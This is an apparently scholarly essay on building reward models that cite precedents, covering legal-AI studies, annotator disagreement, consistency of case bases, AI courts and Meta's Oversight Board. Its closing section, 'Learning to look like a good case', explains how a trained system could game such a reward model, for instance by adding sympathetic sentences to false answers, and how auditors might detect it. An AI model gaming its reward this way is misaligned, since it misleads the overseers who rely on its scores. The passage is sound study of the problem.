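A cited case may have the right factors but carry no authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that whether a real source supports a legal claim depends partly on its date, jurisdiction and status.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled earlier ones, and asked which cases the Court had overruled. The median decision was about 17,600 words long. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer for 73.3% of the 236 items and GPT-5 for 71.2%, while the other three scored between 0.9% and 33.5%. Some wrong answers named just one of two overruled cases, and others named a case that the Court had only mentioned.

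The models did no better overall when the question named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 scored 75.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.4% because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Both scored 100% when the question reversed the two cases. The researchers infer that the models relied on simple logic about dates without understanding the judgments. But the right answer was always "true" in the first version and always "false" in the second, so a general reluctance to answer "true" would produce the same pattern.

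A reward model's developer can avoid this problem by recording in each file whether the case still counts and excluding overruled cases from retrieval. It is harder to record that a later decision has narrowed a case without overruling it, and the experiment left such cases out.

The recorded status has to be correct because models rely heavily on the text they are given. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, for instance by repeal or extension. The table shows the percentage of questions models answered correctly when given no documents, the right documents, or documents with misleading changes to details such as dates and scope.

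| Model | No documents | Right documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the altered documents drew the two stronger models towards particular wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues treat this as excessive deference, since the instructions allowed models to disregard misleading material. But a model often cannot detect that a changed expiry date is false, and developers usually want it to follow the supplied text. A model that ignored its files whenever they conflicted with its training would follow precedent poorly, so it is better to control who can change the files.

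### Combining retrieval with structure

Retrieval and explicit legal structure can also work together. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026), a discussion paper from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, reports a test in which seven models predicted and justified 13 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. Given only a summary of the facts, the models predicted 72.9% of the outcomes correctly. The researchers then gave the models different kinds of help.

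| Help given | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Outline of the Court's four-stage legal test | +2.0 (not significant) |
| Similar passages from the Court's guide to its case law | +7.3 |
| Material from a map of legal questions and the cases on them | +14.3 |
| Both kinds of material, side by side | +17.2 |
| Both, combined into an outline for the particular case | +22.7 |

The outline of the test, which resembles a bare list of factors, hardly helped by itself. Similar passages alone helped on average, but they lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 85% to 54% at its high reasoning setting. The combined outline raised it to 100%. This suggests that a list of factors needs decided examples to show how each factor applies, and that similar cases are more useful when each is linked to the question it answers.

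With only 13 cases, though, a few predictions make a large difference, and GPT-4o's rise from 77% to 100% with the combined outline comes from just three. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 finished training before the Court decided any of the cases, which should rule out memorised answers. But GPT-5 prepared the combined outlines, and its training data may have included some of the decisions. Its instructions excluded predictions, but its choice of decisive questions could still have hinted at the outcomes. DeepSeek-R1, however, did better with the similar passages alone (100%) than with the combined outline (85%).

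Language models also graded the justifications. Higher grades correlated only weakly with more accurate predictions, and the correlation was even weaker with retrieved passages. A developer who chooses a retrieval method based on prediction accuracy could therefore end up recording poor justifications.

### Who would write the factors for reward data

CATO uses 26 factors for one kind of lawsuit. General-purpose reward data includes medical questions, code, poems and jokes, and nobody has a settled list of the factors that matter in all of them.

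Experts can write the most precise definitions, but even one factor takes a lot of care to define. To help annotators judge whether legal sources support an answer, the instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) separate the main conclusion from secondary claims, define four levels of support, and state that "topical overlap alone is not support". Such definitions would help different coders reach the same result. But workshops like those for the case repositories would be hard to repeat for every kind of request, and Fungwacharakorn and colleagues note that no initial list of factors can be complete because new cases bring new ones.

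Developers can find factors with less effort in the explanations that annotators give for their preferences. If many annotators write that an answer sounded too certain, a developer can make that a factor. These explanations come from the people whose judgments the reward model is supposed to reproduce, and they also supply the reasons that the reason model needs. But people leave out what they take for granted. *Know Your Limits*, a study of inferences from contracts, found that a substantial proportion of legally sound inferences do not follow formally without unstated assumptions. Similarly, the reviewer who accepted No. 87 might have written only "clear and accurate", without mentioning that the user had named a country.

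The table shows the result if the list then omits that factor. Answering directly favors acceptance, and stating one country's rule as certain favors rejection.

| Case | Factors on the list | Omitted factor: user named the country | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 87, rental deposit | Answers directly; states one rule as certain | Yes | Acceptable |
| No. 212, inheritance | Answers directly; states one rule as certain | No | Not acceptable |
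| New deposit answer | Answers directly; states one rule as certain | No | Undecided |

All three cases have the same factors on this list. If the case base contained No. 87 but not No. 212, both binding models would force the reward model to accept the new answer. If it contains both, the precedents contradict each other, and a developer might blame the annotators and overrule one of two correct decisions. Adding the omitted factor as one that favors acceptance removes the contradiction, provided that the reviewer's reason for No. 87 includes it. No. 212 then forces the reward model to reject the new answer.

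Factors proposed by a language model could help resolve contradictions of this kind. The model could read the full texts of Nos. 87 and 212 and suggest what distinguishes them, and it could do this for far more cases than experts could. But any two texts differ in many ways, and the model might propose their subject or length instead of the country. A person should decide whether the proposed factor is a good reason for different verdicts, then check it against cases the model did not see. The reward model must not add factors while it is scoring, because it could then invent a distinction whenever a precedent conflicted with its score.

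The three sources therefore suit different stages. Annotators' explanations can provide a first list of factors for common kinds of request, a model can look for gaps, and experts can define the factors in fields where mistakes could do serious harm. None of them will reliably find a missing factor that has not yet produced a contradiction, as when the case base contains only No. 87. The developer also has to code the old cases again for each new factor, which requires keeping the original questions and answers. If the file on No. 87 held only its list of factors, nobody could later find out whether the user had named a country.

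## Can preference labels serve as precedents?

Even a perfectly coded case is only as good a precedent as its verdict. The Court of Appeal had the legal power to settle the dispute in *Merritt*, it published its reasons, and its judges knew that lower courts would have to follow them. An annotator who marks an answer as acceptable usually has a couple of minutes, gives no reason, and doesn't know that the label might be used to decide other cases. Someone who objects to a score based on No. 87 could fairly ask why the score should depend on that annotator's opinion.

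### What an annotator contributes

The answer depends on what the label was for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the developer's staff, who lack the time to judge every output. The right label is whatever the staff would have chosen, so the staff can freely overrule an annotator. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worked much like this. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotator applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a soft minimum.

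Under the evidence model, a label is a reason to believe something, for instance that an answer is false or that most people would find it offensive. Its weight depends on what the annotator knows, or on how well the annotators as a group represent the community.

On the authority model, a label counts because of who gave it. The annotators settle what the system should do, and they need not claim to have found the correct answer. Coyne thinks it implausible that a single annotator has this authority. A random or representative group might have it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", but the developer would probably also have to consent.

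Labels have something like the force of a court's decision only under the authority model, which gives that force to a group. A label that extends the developer's judgment can bind the reward model, much as a manager's instruction binds an employee, but it can't bind the developer. A label that serves as evidence binds nobody, because reasonable people change their minds when they find better evidence.

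The right role for preference labels also depends on the question. Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy, the extension model for style, and the authority model for political controversies, such as whether a system should say who won a disputed election. If that is right, precedent should not be binding on factual questions, since a past label cannot make a dose of medicine safe. Binding precedent suits house style, which the developer is entitled to settle, and political questions that a representative panel has settled.

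The annotators behind existing labels rarely had a clear role. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they had to guess whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. Two of their labels might conflict only because the annotators applied different standards. Coyne also warns that a developer can shift responsibility onto annotators by advertising their independence while keeping control over their verdicts. A score that cited "human reviewers" would be open to the same abuse unless the file recorded who they were and in what capacity they decided.

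### One wrong label among many

The difference between evidence and precedent matters most when some of the labels are wrong. Suppose annotators independently judge a question with a clear answer, and each is right 70% of the time. A majority vote among five annotators will be right about 84% of the time, and a vote among 25 about 98%. Ordinary reward models benefit from having many labels in a similar way, because each label has only a small effect on the parameters.

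Under the result model, by contrast, one wrong label decides every new case that is at least as strong for the same outcome. An error rate that hardly matters in training could therefore make a case base unreliable, and the risk grows with the number of labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, a set of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong label, and a set of 100 has a 99% chance.

Averaging works only if the errors are independent and there is a right answer to find. Research on annotators casts doubt on both assumptions.

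### How far annotators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Excluding ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

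Most of these disagreements don't look like mistakes. The researchers read a sample of disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Even in the last row, carelessness doesn't explain everything, since two annotators can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. However, the causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the researchers agreed only moderately about them (kappa was just under 0.6).

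Other studies also find differences too orderly to be noise. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of the same answer often form clusters or opposite camps, whereas random error would scatter them around an average. A majority vote hides such camps, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent particular social groups. If the majority's choice became a binding precedent, the minority would also lose every later case of that kind.

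A label may also reflect no settled preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% agreement where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but labels that change this often would be unreliable precedents.

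Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give a more extreme example of an annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They also found that inconsistency can push ratings in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Averaging over more of the same annotators would not close a gap like this. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right, because somebody who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

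These three explanations call for different treatment. Review can correct an error, and a better question may help someone with no settled view. A real difference in values needs either a decision by someone entitled to make it or a policy of leaving such cases open.

### Measuring whether a dataset obeys precedent

A developer can measure how often a set of labels would conflict as precedents before using any of them. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) treats each row of a dataset as a decided case. It applies the result model because training data has outcomes but no stated reasons. A case is consistent if no case in the dataset forces the opposite outcome on it, and the consistency percentage is the share of cases that are consistent.

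The test requires knowing which outcome each feature favours. In their main method, the researchers determined this by fitting a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and checking the direction of each feature's effect.

| Dataset | Cases | What determined the labels | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, records of US defendants | 5,873 | Whether the person reoffended within two years | 8.1% |
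| Ages and prior offences from COMPAS, relabelled | 907 | A short rule for predicting reoffending | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | A formula for the duty to repair damage | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | Six conditions for eligibility | 48.5% |
| The same benefit without three of its features | 96,348 | Five simpler conditions | 100% |

Two people account for most of the inconsistency in the COMPAS data. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend, and the other was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did. Treated as a precedent, his case requires a prediction of "will not reoffend" for anyone whose record is no worse on any feature, which covers 4,036 of the 5,873 cases. Her case requires the opposite prediction for nearly 5,000. Together, these predictions contradict the actual outcomes in 4,061 cases, about three-quarters of all the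 inconsistent cases. Van Woerkom and colleagues find this unsurprising, since people do not base their decision to reoffend on what earlier defendants did. The contradictions disappeared when a rule supplied the labels instead.

Consistency can be low even when every label is correct. The labels in the welfare dataset follow the eligibility conditions exactly, yet fewer than half of the cases are consistent. The benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital, and it requires a short distance if the spouse is an in-patient and a long one if the spouse is an out-patient, so a longer distance favours eligibility in some cases and ineligibility in others. Removing distance, type of patient and sex, and simplifying the conditions to match, raised consistency to 100%. Length would cause the same problem in preference data, because more detail improves a tutorial but makes a quick answer worse.

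High consistency can be misleading too. On a dataset about customers leaving a telephone company, consistency was 95.6% when logistic regression set the directions and 59.2% with a simpler method. But with logistic regression, 6,009 of the 7,010 cases were landmarks, van Woerkom and colleagues' term for cases whose outcome no other case forces. Most cases avoided contradiction largely because they had no bearing on one another, and such a case base would constrain very little.

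The tested datasets did not include preference labels. Like the rule-based datasets, these labels come from people applying standards, but as with COMPAS, nobody consults the earlier cases. The rates of disagreement above suggest a low score, since one dissenting label can make many others inconsistent. Suppose 20 annotators compare the same two answers and 19 prefer the first. Agreement is 95%, but consistency is 0%, because each of the 20 verdicts contradicts another verdict on identical facts.

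### Repairing a case base that contradicts itself

The original reason model assumes a consistent case base. If the case base already contained a contradiction, every new decision would fail the model's consistency test. In *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a decision be permissible as long as it adds no new contradiction. Canavotto proves that at least one verdict is always permissible under this rule, and that the rule forbids a decision only if some precedent defeats it and none supports it.

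- A precedent defeats the proposed decision if it went the other way, its reason is present in the new case, and the proposed reason was present in the precedent.
- A precedent supports the proposed decision if it went the same way, the proposed reason includes the precedent's reason, and the precedent had every opposing factor that the new case has.

Real courts have other ways of resolving conflicts. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalises two of them, the rank of the court and the date of the decision. Higher courts bind lower ones, and a court with the power to do so can overrule an earlier decision. A decision made in ignorance of a binding precedent does not bind anyone.

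The following conflict, adapted from a trade secret example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, shows how much the choice of repair matters.

| Response | Factors for acceptance | Factors for rejection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Answers | Overlong; needless referral | A senior panel accepted it in January because it answers |
| Q | Answers; states uncertainty | Overlong | A single reviewer rejected it in June because it is overlong |
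| New | Answers; states uncertainty | Overlong; needless referral | Undecided |

P and Q contradict each other, because Q lost despite having one more merit and one fewer fault. Canavotto's test therefore permits either verdict on the new response. The reward model may accept the response because it answers the question, a decision that Q defeats but P supports. The model may also reject the response because it is too long, a decision that P defeats but Q supports.

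Priority by time alone settles the case by following Q and rejecting, while priority by rank alone settles it by following P and accepting. Di Florio and colleagues would favor rank here, because the reviewer in June should have followed the panel. If the panel had made both decisions and had the power to overrule itself, Q would have replaced P and the verdict would be rejection.

Where both verdicts are permissible, Canavotto suggests counting each decision's supporters and defeaters and preferring the one with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. With only P and Q, the two sides are tied. Suppose that in March another reviewer accepted a response that matched P except for its polite tone, again because it answered. Acceptance then has two supporters and one defeater, and rejection has one supporter and two defeaters. Counting now favours acceptance, while the most recent decision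 still favours rejection. Counting also lets near-copies of one case outvote the rest, as in the voting system from Xiaohongshu.

Recency alone is a poor way to decide which of two conflicting preference labels should prevail. A court that overrules a case knows which case it is overruling, whereas an annotator would override an earlier label without intending to. Giving priority to senior reviewers' labels works better, provided that those reviewers have authority over the question and not just longer service.

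Canavotto's test needs no information about who decided or when, and it stops a wrong label from forcing a verdict wherever a contrary label supports the other side, but it leaves those cases open. An equivalent test on COMPAS would permit either outcome for the 92% of records that are inconsistent. If a reward model's case base were equally inconsistent, the learned scorer would decide almost every case, and it would probably have learned from the same conflicting labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format.

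### What a label would need in order to bind

To serve as a precedent, a preference label would need to come from a named person or panel whose role is recorded. A member of the developer's staff could decide questions of style, while a representative group should decide contested political questions. Whoever decides would have to know that the decision will bind later cases, and give the shortest reason they consider sufficient. Someone else would then check the reason, search for contrary precedents, and either resolve any conflict or pass it to someone more senior.

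Such care does seem to improve agreement. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged each comparison against its own written criterion and reached an alpha of 0.701, where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. (Alpha and kappa are related but not interchangeable.) But the project discarded 23% of its samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the students could not agree. A case base built this way would offer little guidance on the most disputed questions, where people most want a settled answer.

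Reasoned and reviewed labels would cost much more than ordinary ones. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour and judged up to 15 pairs in about half an hour, which is roughly two minutes and 47 cents per label. There seems to be no published price for a reasoned and reviewed label, so any comparison rests on assumptions. If the first decision takes 15 minutes, the review takes ten, and one case in five needs another 15 minutes from a third person, the average is 28 minutes, or 14 times as long. At the same wage, each label would cost about $6.50. With specialists at $60 an hour, it would cost $28, or 60 times as much as an ordinary label.

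At the specialist rate, the money for 100,000 ordinary labels would buy about 1,700 precedents. That is few for a general-purpose reward model but a lot for a narrow field. Bench-Capon estimated that fewer than 150 precedents could settle every issue in CATO's trade secret cases, so the same budget might cover about 11 fields of that size.

Developers could save money by fully reviewing only the labels that are landmarks. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that the landmarks alone force every outcome that the full case base forces, and COMPAS has only 88 of them among its 5,873 records. A developer could collect ordinary labels, use a program to find the landmarks, and send those for full review. Reviewing 88 cases would cost about $2,500 at the specialist rate. The review would take several rounds, because correcting a wrong landmark can turn cases whose outcomes it forced into landmarks.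 The saving also depends on how often one case forces the outcome of another. If preference data resembled the telephone company's records, where 86% of the cases were landmarks, reviewers would have to check nearly every label.

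## Could people contest a score, and could overseers audit it?

Reviewers will miss some wrong labels even if they check every landmark, and a reward model can still do harm by applying a sound case to the wrong output. People therefore need a way to challenge scores as well as stored cases. For a challenge to work, someone must tell the affected person about the decision and give a reason specific enough to dispute. Some person or body must have the power to change the result. A successful challenge must also change how the system treats later cases, or the next person with the same complaint will have to start again.

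Citing precedents gives people a reason they can challenge and makes it easier to apply a correction to later cases. The developer or the law has to provide notice and the power to change a result.

### Three objections to a cited score

Suppose a legal advice charity thinks the deposit answer deserved more than 0.2. The table lists three objections the charity could raise and what the developer would have to do if each succeeded. The facts in each objection are invented.

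| Objection | Example | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| The case is different | The user mentioned "my flat in Leeds", so the country was clear, unlike in Nos. 212 and 340 | Correct the factors recorded for this output, score it again, and look for the same error elsewhere |
| A closer case went the other way | In No. 455, which the record omits, a reviewer accepted a similar answer about a rental deposit | Add No. 455, score the output again, and find out why the search missed it |
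| The case was wrongly decided | The inheritance rule in No. 212 is the same in every country that the service covers, so the reviewer had no reason to reject the answer | Overrule No. 212 and recompute every score that depended on it |

Even if the charity's second objection is right and No. 455 is the closer case, whether the verdict changes depends on how the system uses precedents. If precedents are binding and No. 455 forces acceptance, the verdict has to change unless another precedent conflicts with No. 455. In a nearest-neighbour vote, No. 455 adds one vote, which may not change the verdict. If a judge model reads the cases, the developer can only add No. 455 to the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

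The third objection has the widest effect. Every record lists its citations, so a program can find all the scores that cited No. 212. But reviewers may also have relied on No. 212 when they decided newer cases, so each stored case should list the precedents used to decide it.

Recomputing scores takes less compute than retraining a language model. But a model already trained on the old scores will keep behaving the same way until the developer retrains it.

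### Proposals for AI courts

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes an AI Court to hear such objections. The public would help write a constitution for AI, and the law would require or strongly encourage developers to train their most powerful models on it. Anyone who believed that a system had violated the constitution could bring a case to the court, which would publish its rulings in a repository. Developers would use these rulings, which Abiri calls AI case law, to train new models. The models could also cite the rulings, and people could then argue that their own case was different or that the court had decided the earlier case wrongly.

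In Abiri's example, a lending system refuses qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. A court rules that this violates a principle of fairness, and later models learn to avoid the pattern. But such a case would be hard to build from individual records, because the unfairness is a difference between two refusal rates, and each refusal might cite a plausible precedent. To find it, an auditor would have to compare the scores of many similar applications.

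Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and acknowledges that courts would struggle to review the individual decisions of a deployed model. Developers can't constantly retrain such models, so a ruling would mainly affect the next model. Somebody who won a case might therefore have no immediate remedy, even if the ruling led to a better system a year later.

In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) propose a court inside the AI company. Users would flag an answer with a button and a few sentences of explanation, and a model could flag its own uncertain cases. An AI system would sort the complaints by whether the rules were ambiguous, whether precedent had already settled the point, and how many users the issue affected. Five to seven full-time staff would choose the cases to hear, invite written comments from the public, and publish their opinions. The company would use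 the opinions as training examples and as a reference that models could consult while answering.

Darmon and Reed place the court inside the company because its members need technical knowledge and because outsiders cannot change a model's parameters. The drawback is that the company judges its own product, although they are open to outside or elected members later. They also suggest keeping the caseload manageable by screening out issues that too few users have flagged. This might exclude a rare but serious fault, and it could easily let through an issue pushed by an organised campaign.

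Darmon and Reed expect training to generalise from a few well-reasoned opinions. If it does, each opinion will affect many answers, but nobody will be able to predict which ones. A ruling added to a binding case base would have a narrower effect, and people could check it, because a program could list every stored output whose verdict had changed.

### Precedent at Meta's Oversight Board

The closest existing practice is the appeals process of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), people who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask for a review and submit a written statement. The Board explains its ruling in plain language, and Meta must carry it out unless doing so could break the law. The Board's earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially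 similar, so they fall between binding and advisory precedents.

According to Social Media Today, the Board received almost 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500. It chooses cases likely to guide later decisions, so the small number would matter less if each ruling settled many other complaints. But under the charter, Meta only has to consider applying a ruling to "identical content with parallel context", and Meta judges whether that is feasible. Darmon and Reed regard this narrow reach as part of the Board's deepest mistake. They add that slow, part-time decision-making kept the Board's total below 250 cases in five years, whereas User Rights, a newer private body that hears similar disputes in Europe, reviews thousands a year.

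The effects the Oversight Board has measured came mostly from changes to Meta's rules and software. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, reports that Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts after the Board persuaded Meta to allow it. The slogan can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The review also reports that after Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the daily number of posts that contained it and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Events in the news may have contributed to both increases. Since 2024, following the Board's recommendations, Meta has also told users which policy it thinks they violated, which gives them something to dispute.

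The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts 74% of 317 recommendations in a category that includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. The Board's five-year review lists 75% simply as "implemented", but the share that has led to a completed change may well be lower.

Douek's *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) credits the Board with real reforms but calls its use of its own precedents "perfunctory". Three cases about warning screens show the problem. In June 2022 the Board approved a screen over a graphic video of a wounded person in Sudan, because viewers could still choose to watch. Five months later it rejected a screen over a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body in Ukraine, and listed the Sudan case among its sources without discussing it. In June 2023 it approved a screen over a video of Armenian prisoners and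 casualties, and barely explained why the Ukraine case had come out differently.

Douek points out that the Board could have distinguished the Sudan and Ukraine cases by how graphic the images were. A record with a compulsory entry for contrary cases would have made this omission obvious, although a panel could fill the entry with a single empty sentence. Douek also identifies a reason why the Board faces little pressure to be consistent: nobody can appeal its decisions, no lower court has to interpret them, and no litigants search them for support.

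The Oversight Board's powers also depend on Meta, the company it reviews. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* warns against comparing the Board to a domestic court, which works within a stable legal system with powers of enforcement. The Board dealt mainly with individual posts for its first five years. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the Board's first review of how Meta disables whole accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Board found "due process concerns". A court for reward models would have the same problem if the developer could decide which scores it examined.

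### Scores that nobody sees

Someone whose post Meta removes at least knows that the post is gone, but no one is in that position with a reward score. Suppose a training run scores eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts. Those 800,000 scores will affect users who arrive months later with different questions and see answers that the reward model may never have scored.

Users could still start a challenge by complaining about the answer. The developer would then score the answer with the reward model and produce a record with citations. If the score is high, the user can contest the cited cases. If the score is low, it already matches the user's complaint, so the fault lies in some other part of training and arguing about precedents will not fix it. To do this, the developer has to keep the versions of the reward model and case base used in the training run.

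This approach misses faults that users don't notice. A tenant who receives a confident but false answer about a deposit may believe it. People who never use the system, such as the tenant's landlord, may not know there was an answer.

A language model could stand in for the missing litigants by challenging a sample of scores. For each one, it would search the case base for contrary precedents and argue for the opposite verdict, building on HYPO, which already drafted arguments for both sides. If it challenged 1% of the 800,000 scores and a program dismissed 95% of the challenges as inconsistent with the case base, human reviewers would have 400 left, which would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. A challenger built on the same language model as the reward model might fail to notice the reward model's mistakes, so the developer should plant some known errors and count how many it finds.

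### Choosing what to audit

Overseers can check only a small share of the scores, and the best way to choose them depends on the fault. A random sample is the right tool for estimating how common errors are. If a proportion p of records has a serious error, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Random sampling is poor at catching a new exploit before it spreads. If 1% of records contain errors, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if a system in training has found an exploit that affects only one score in 10,000, an auditor would need to sample about 30,000 records to have the same chance of including an affected score.

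When the worry is a bad precedent, an expert's time is better spent reviewing the most-cited cases. A small share of the cases would probably receive most of the citations. Suppose the case base holds 1,000 cases, and the second most-cited case receives half as many citations as the first, the third receives one-third as many, and so on. The top 50 would then account for 60% of all citations.

Meta's reviewers add images that break the rules to a bank, and software then removes every matching image. The Oversight Board notes that a wrong entry can affect thousands or even millions of posts. In 2022 it dealt with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that reviewers had wrongly added. The Board asked Meta to recheck any image whose removal users often appealed successfully, and Meta has since built a system to detect sudden spikes in wrongly matched content. For a reward model, the equivalent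 signal would be how often challenges succeed when the score cites a particular case. This signal can't reveal a good precedent that the reward model should cite but never does.

The third option is to review outputs far from any precedent. Under a binding approach, these include the open cases. Under an advisory approach, reviewers could use DA-RAC's difficulty score to find doubtful ones. Errors are likely to be more common in these outputs, and each reviewer's decision can become a new precedent. But distance in an embedding is a weak guide, as No. 87 showed. Chala's *Platform Oversight in Practice* found that the cases in 147 of the Board's decisions were concentrated in a few countries. A case base with the same imbalance would leave whole groups of users far from any precedent, so a developer should look for gaps by language and subject.

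An overseer who combines these methods must keep their results separate. Suppose 5% of scores are in open cases, and 20% of those scores and 2% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate is 2.9%, but an auditor who checked 200 scores of each kind and pooled the results would find 44 errors in 400 and report 11%.

### Whether cited cases help the auditor

All of this assumes that people judge a score better after reading the cited cases. Those cases could help an auditor find an error by showing a difference from the case being scored that the reward model failed to account for. They could also make a wrong score look well supported, especially if the reward model selected them.

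In four of the five groups in Chen and Zhang's study of online moderation, people who read similar cases and then decided freely did not do significantly better than people who used written rules. This result is rather discouraging, but it only partly answers the question. The participants did not see a model's score, so the study can't show whether citations would have increased their trust in a wrong score.

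A developer could test whether citations help auditors by planting errors in a set of records. One group of auditors would see only the output and its score, a second would also see the cases that the reward model cited, and a third would see the strongest contrary cases as well. The developer should count the wrong scores each group catches separately from the correct scores it approves. For example, if 10% of the scores are wrong, auditors without citations might catch 60% of the wrong scores and approve 85% of the correct ones, while auditors with citations might catch 40% and approve 95%. Overall accuracy would then rise from 82.5% to 89.5% with citations, even though the auditors would miss 50% more errors.

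Until such results exist, auditors should probably judge the output before they see its score or citations. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 corrected about twice as many old errors when it could not see the old label. People may not respond the same way, but hiding the score at first takes little effort. The contrary cases should come from a separate search, since the reward model may have left out the best ones.

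### Learning to look like a good case

A system that earns rewards for resembling accepted cases may copy their style without their merits. Social media users already adapt to moderators in a similar way. The Oversight Board uses the term "malign creativity" for coded words and images meant to avoid detection.

The best evidence that reward models can give high scores to bad work comes from models that don't cite cases. Lai and colleagues saw rewards rise while a language model's performance collapsed, and Sodhi and colleagues studied a web page reward model that once preferred a page with broken buttons. If that preference were in the case base as a precedent, a system could earn high scores by making attractive pages that didn't work, and every citation would be accurate.

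Binding precedents offer some protection, but they also create a new exploit. In the earlier worked example, reviewers rejected response B for a false fact, and the reason model then forced the rejection of response C, which had no merit that B lacked. Suppose the list of factors also counts a sympathetic tone as a merit. If the system adds a sympathetic sentence to C, the precedent no longer applies, because no reviewer has decided that a false fact outweighs a sympathetic tone. The learned scorer then decides the case and may well accept C. A system could discover this by trial and error, and would then add sympathetic sentences to false answers.

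Reviewers can close this escape by inventing a case. They write a response with every merit on the list and one false fact, and reject it for the false fact alone. If no earlier decision conflicts with this one, the reason model will reject every response with a false fact, whatever its merits. That may be too strict, since it treats a slightly wrong date like a wrong dose of medicine. The reviewers would need separate factors for trivial and serious errors before using such a case.

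Training can also favour answers that have been miscoded, so a coder that is accurate on ordinary outputs can fail badly on the outputs that training selects. Suppose the coder wrongly credits 2% of bad answers with the merit that a favourable precedent requires. If a developer generates 64 bad answers to a prompt, and the errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that the coder wrongly credits at least one. Training then makes answers like that one more common.

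Auditors could look for several signs that a model has learned to exploit the reward model. Scores might rise without a matching rise in blind human ratings of the same outputs. One easily added merit might suddenly become common, for example if the share of answers with a sympathetic sentence went from 10% to 90%. A few favourable cases might also account for a growing share of the citations. To test a suspicious sentence, auditors could delete it from a sample of answers and see how far the scores fall. A large fall would show that the sentence was raising the scores, though a person would still have to decide whether it should.

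The strongest check may be a second case base that the developer keeps out of training. Its cases would cover the same kinds of question, and reviewers would decide them by the same standards. If outputs do well against the precedents used in training but much worse against the withheld ones, the system has probably learned the peculiarities of particular cases. Withholding cases conflicts with letting people contest scores, because they can't challenge a precedent they aren't allowed to read. The developer could publish the withheld cases after the training run and write new ones for the next run, but this would require another round of careful review.

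## Would a record of cases reveal value drift?

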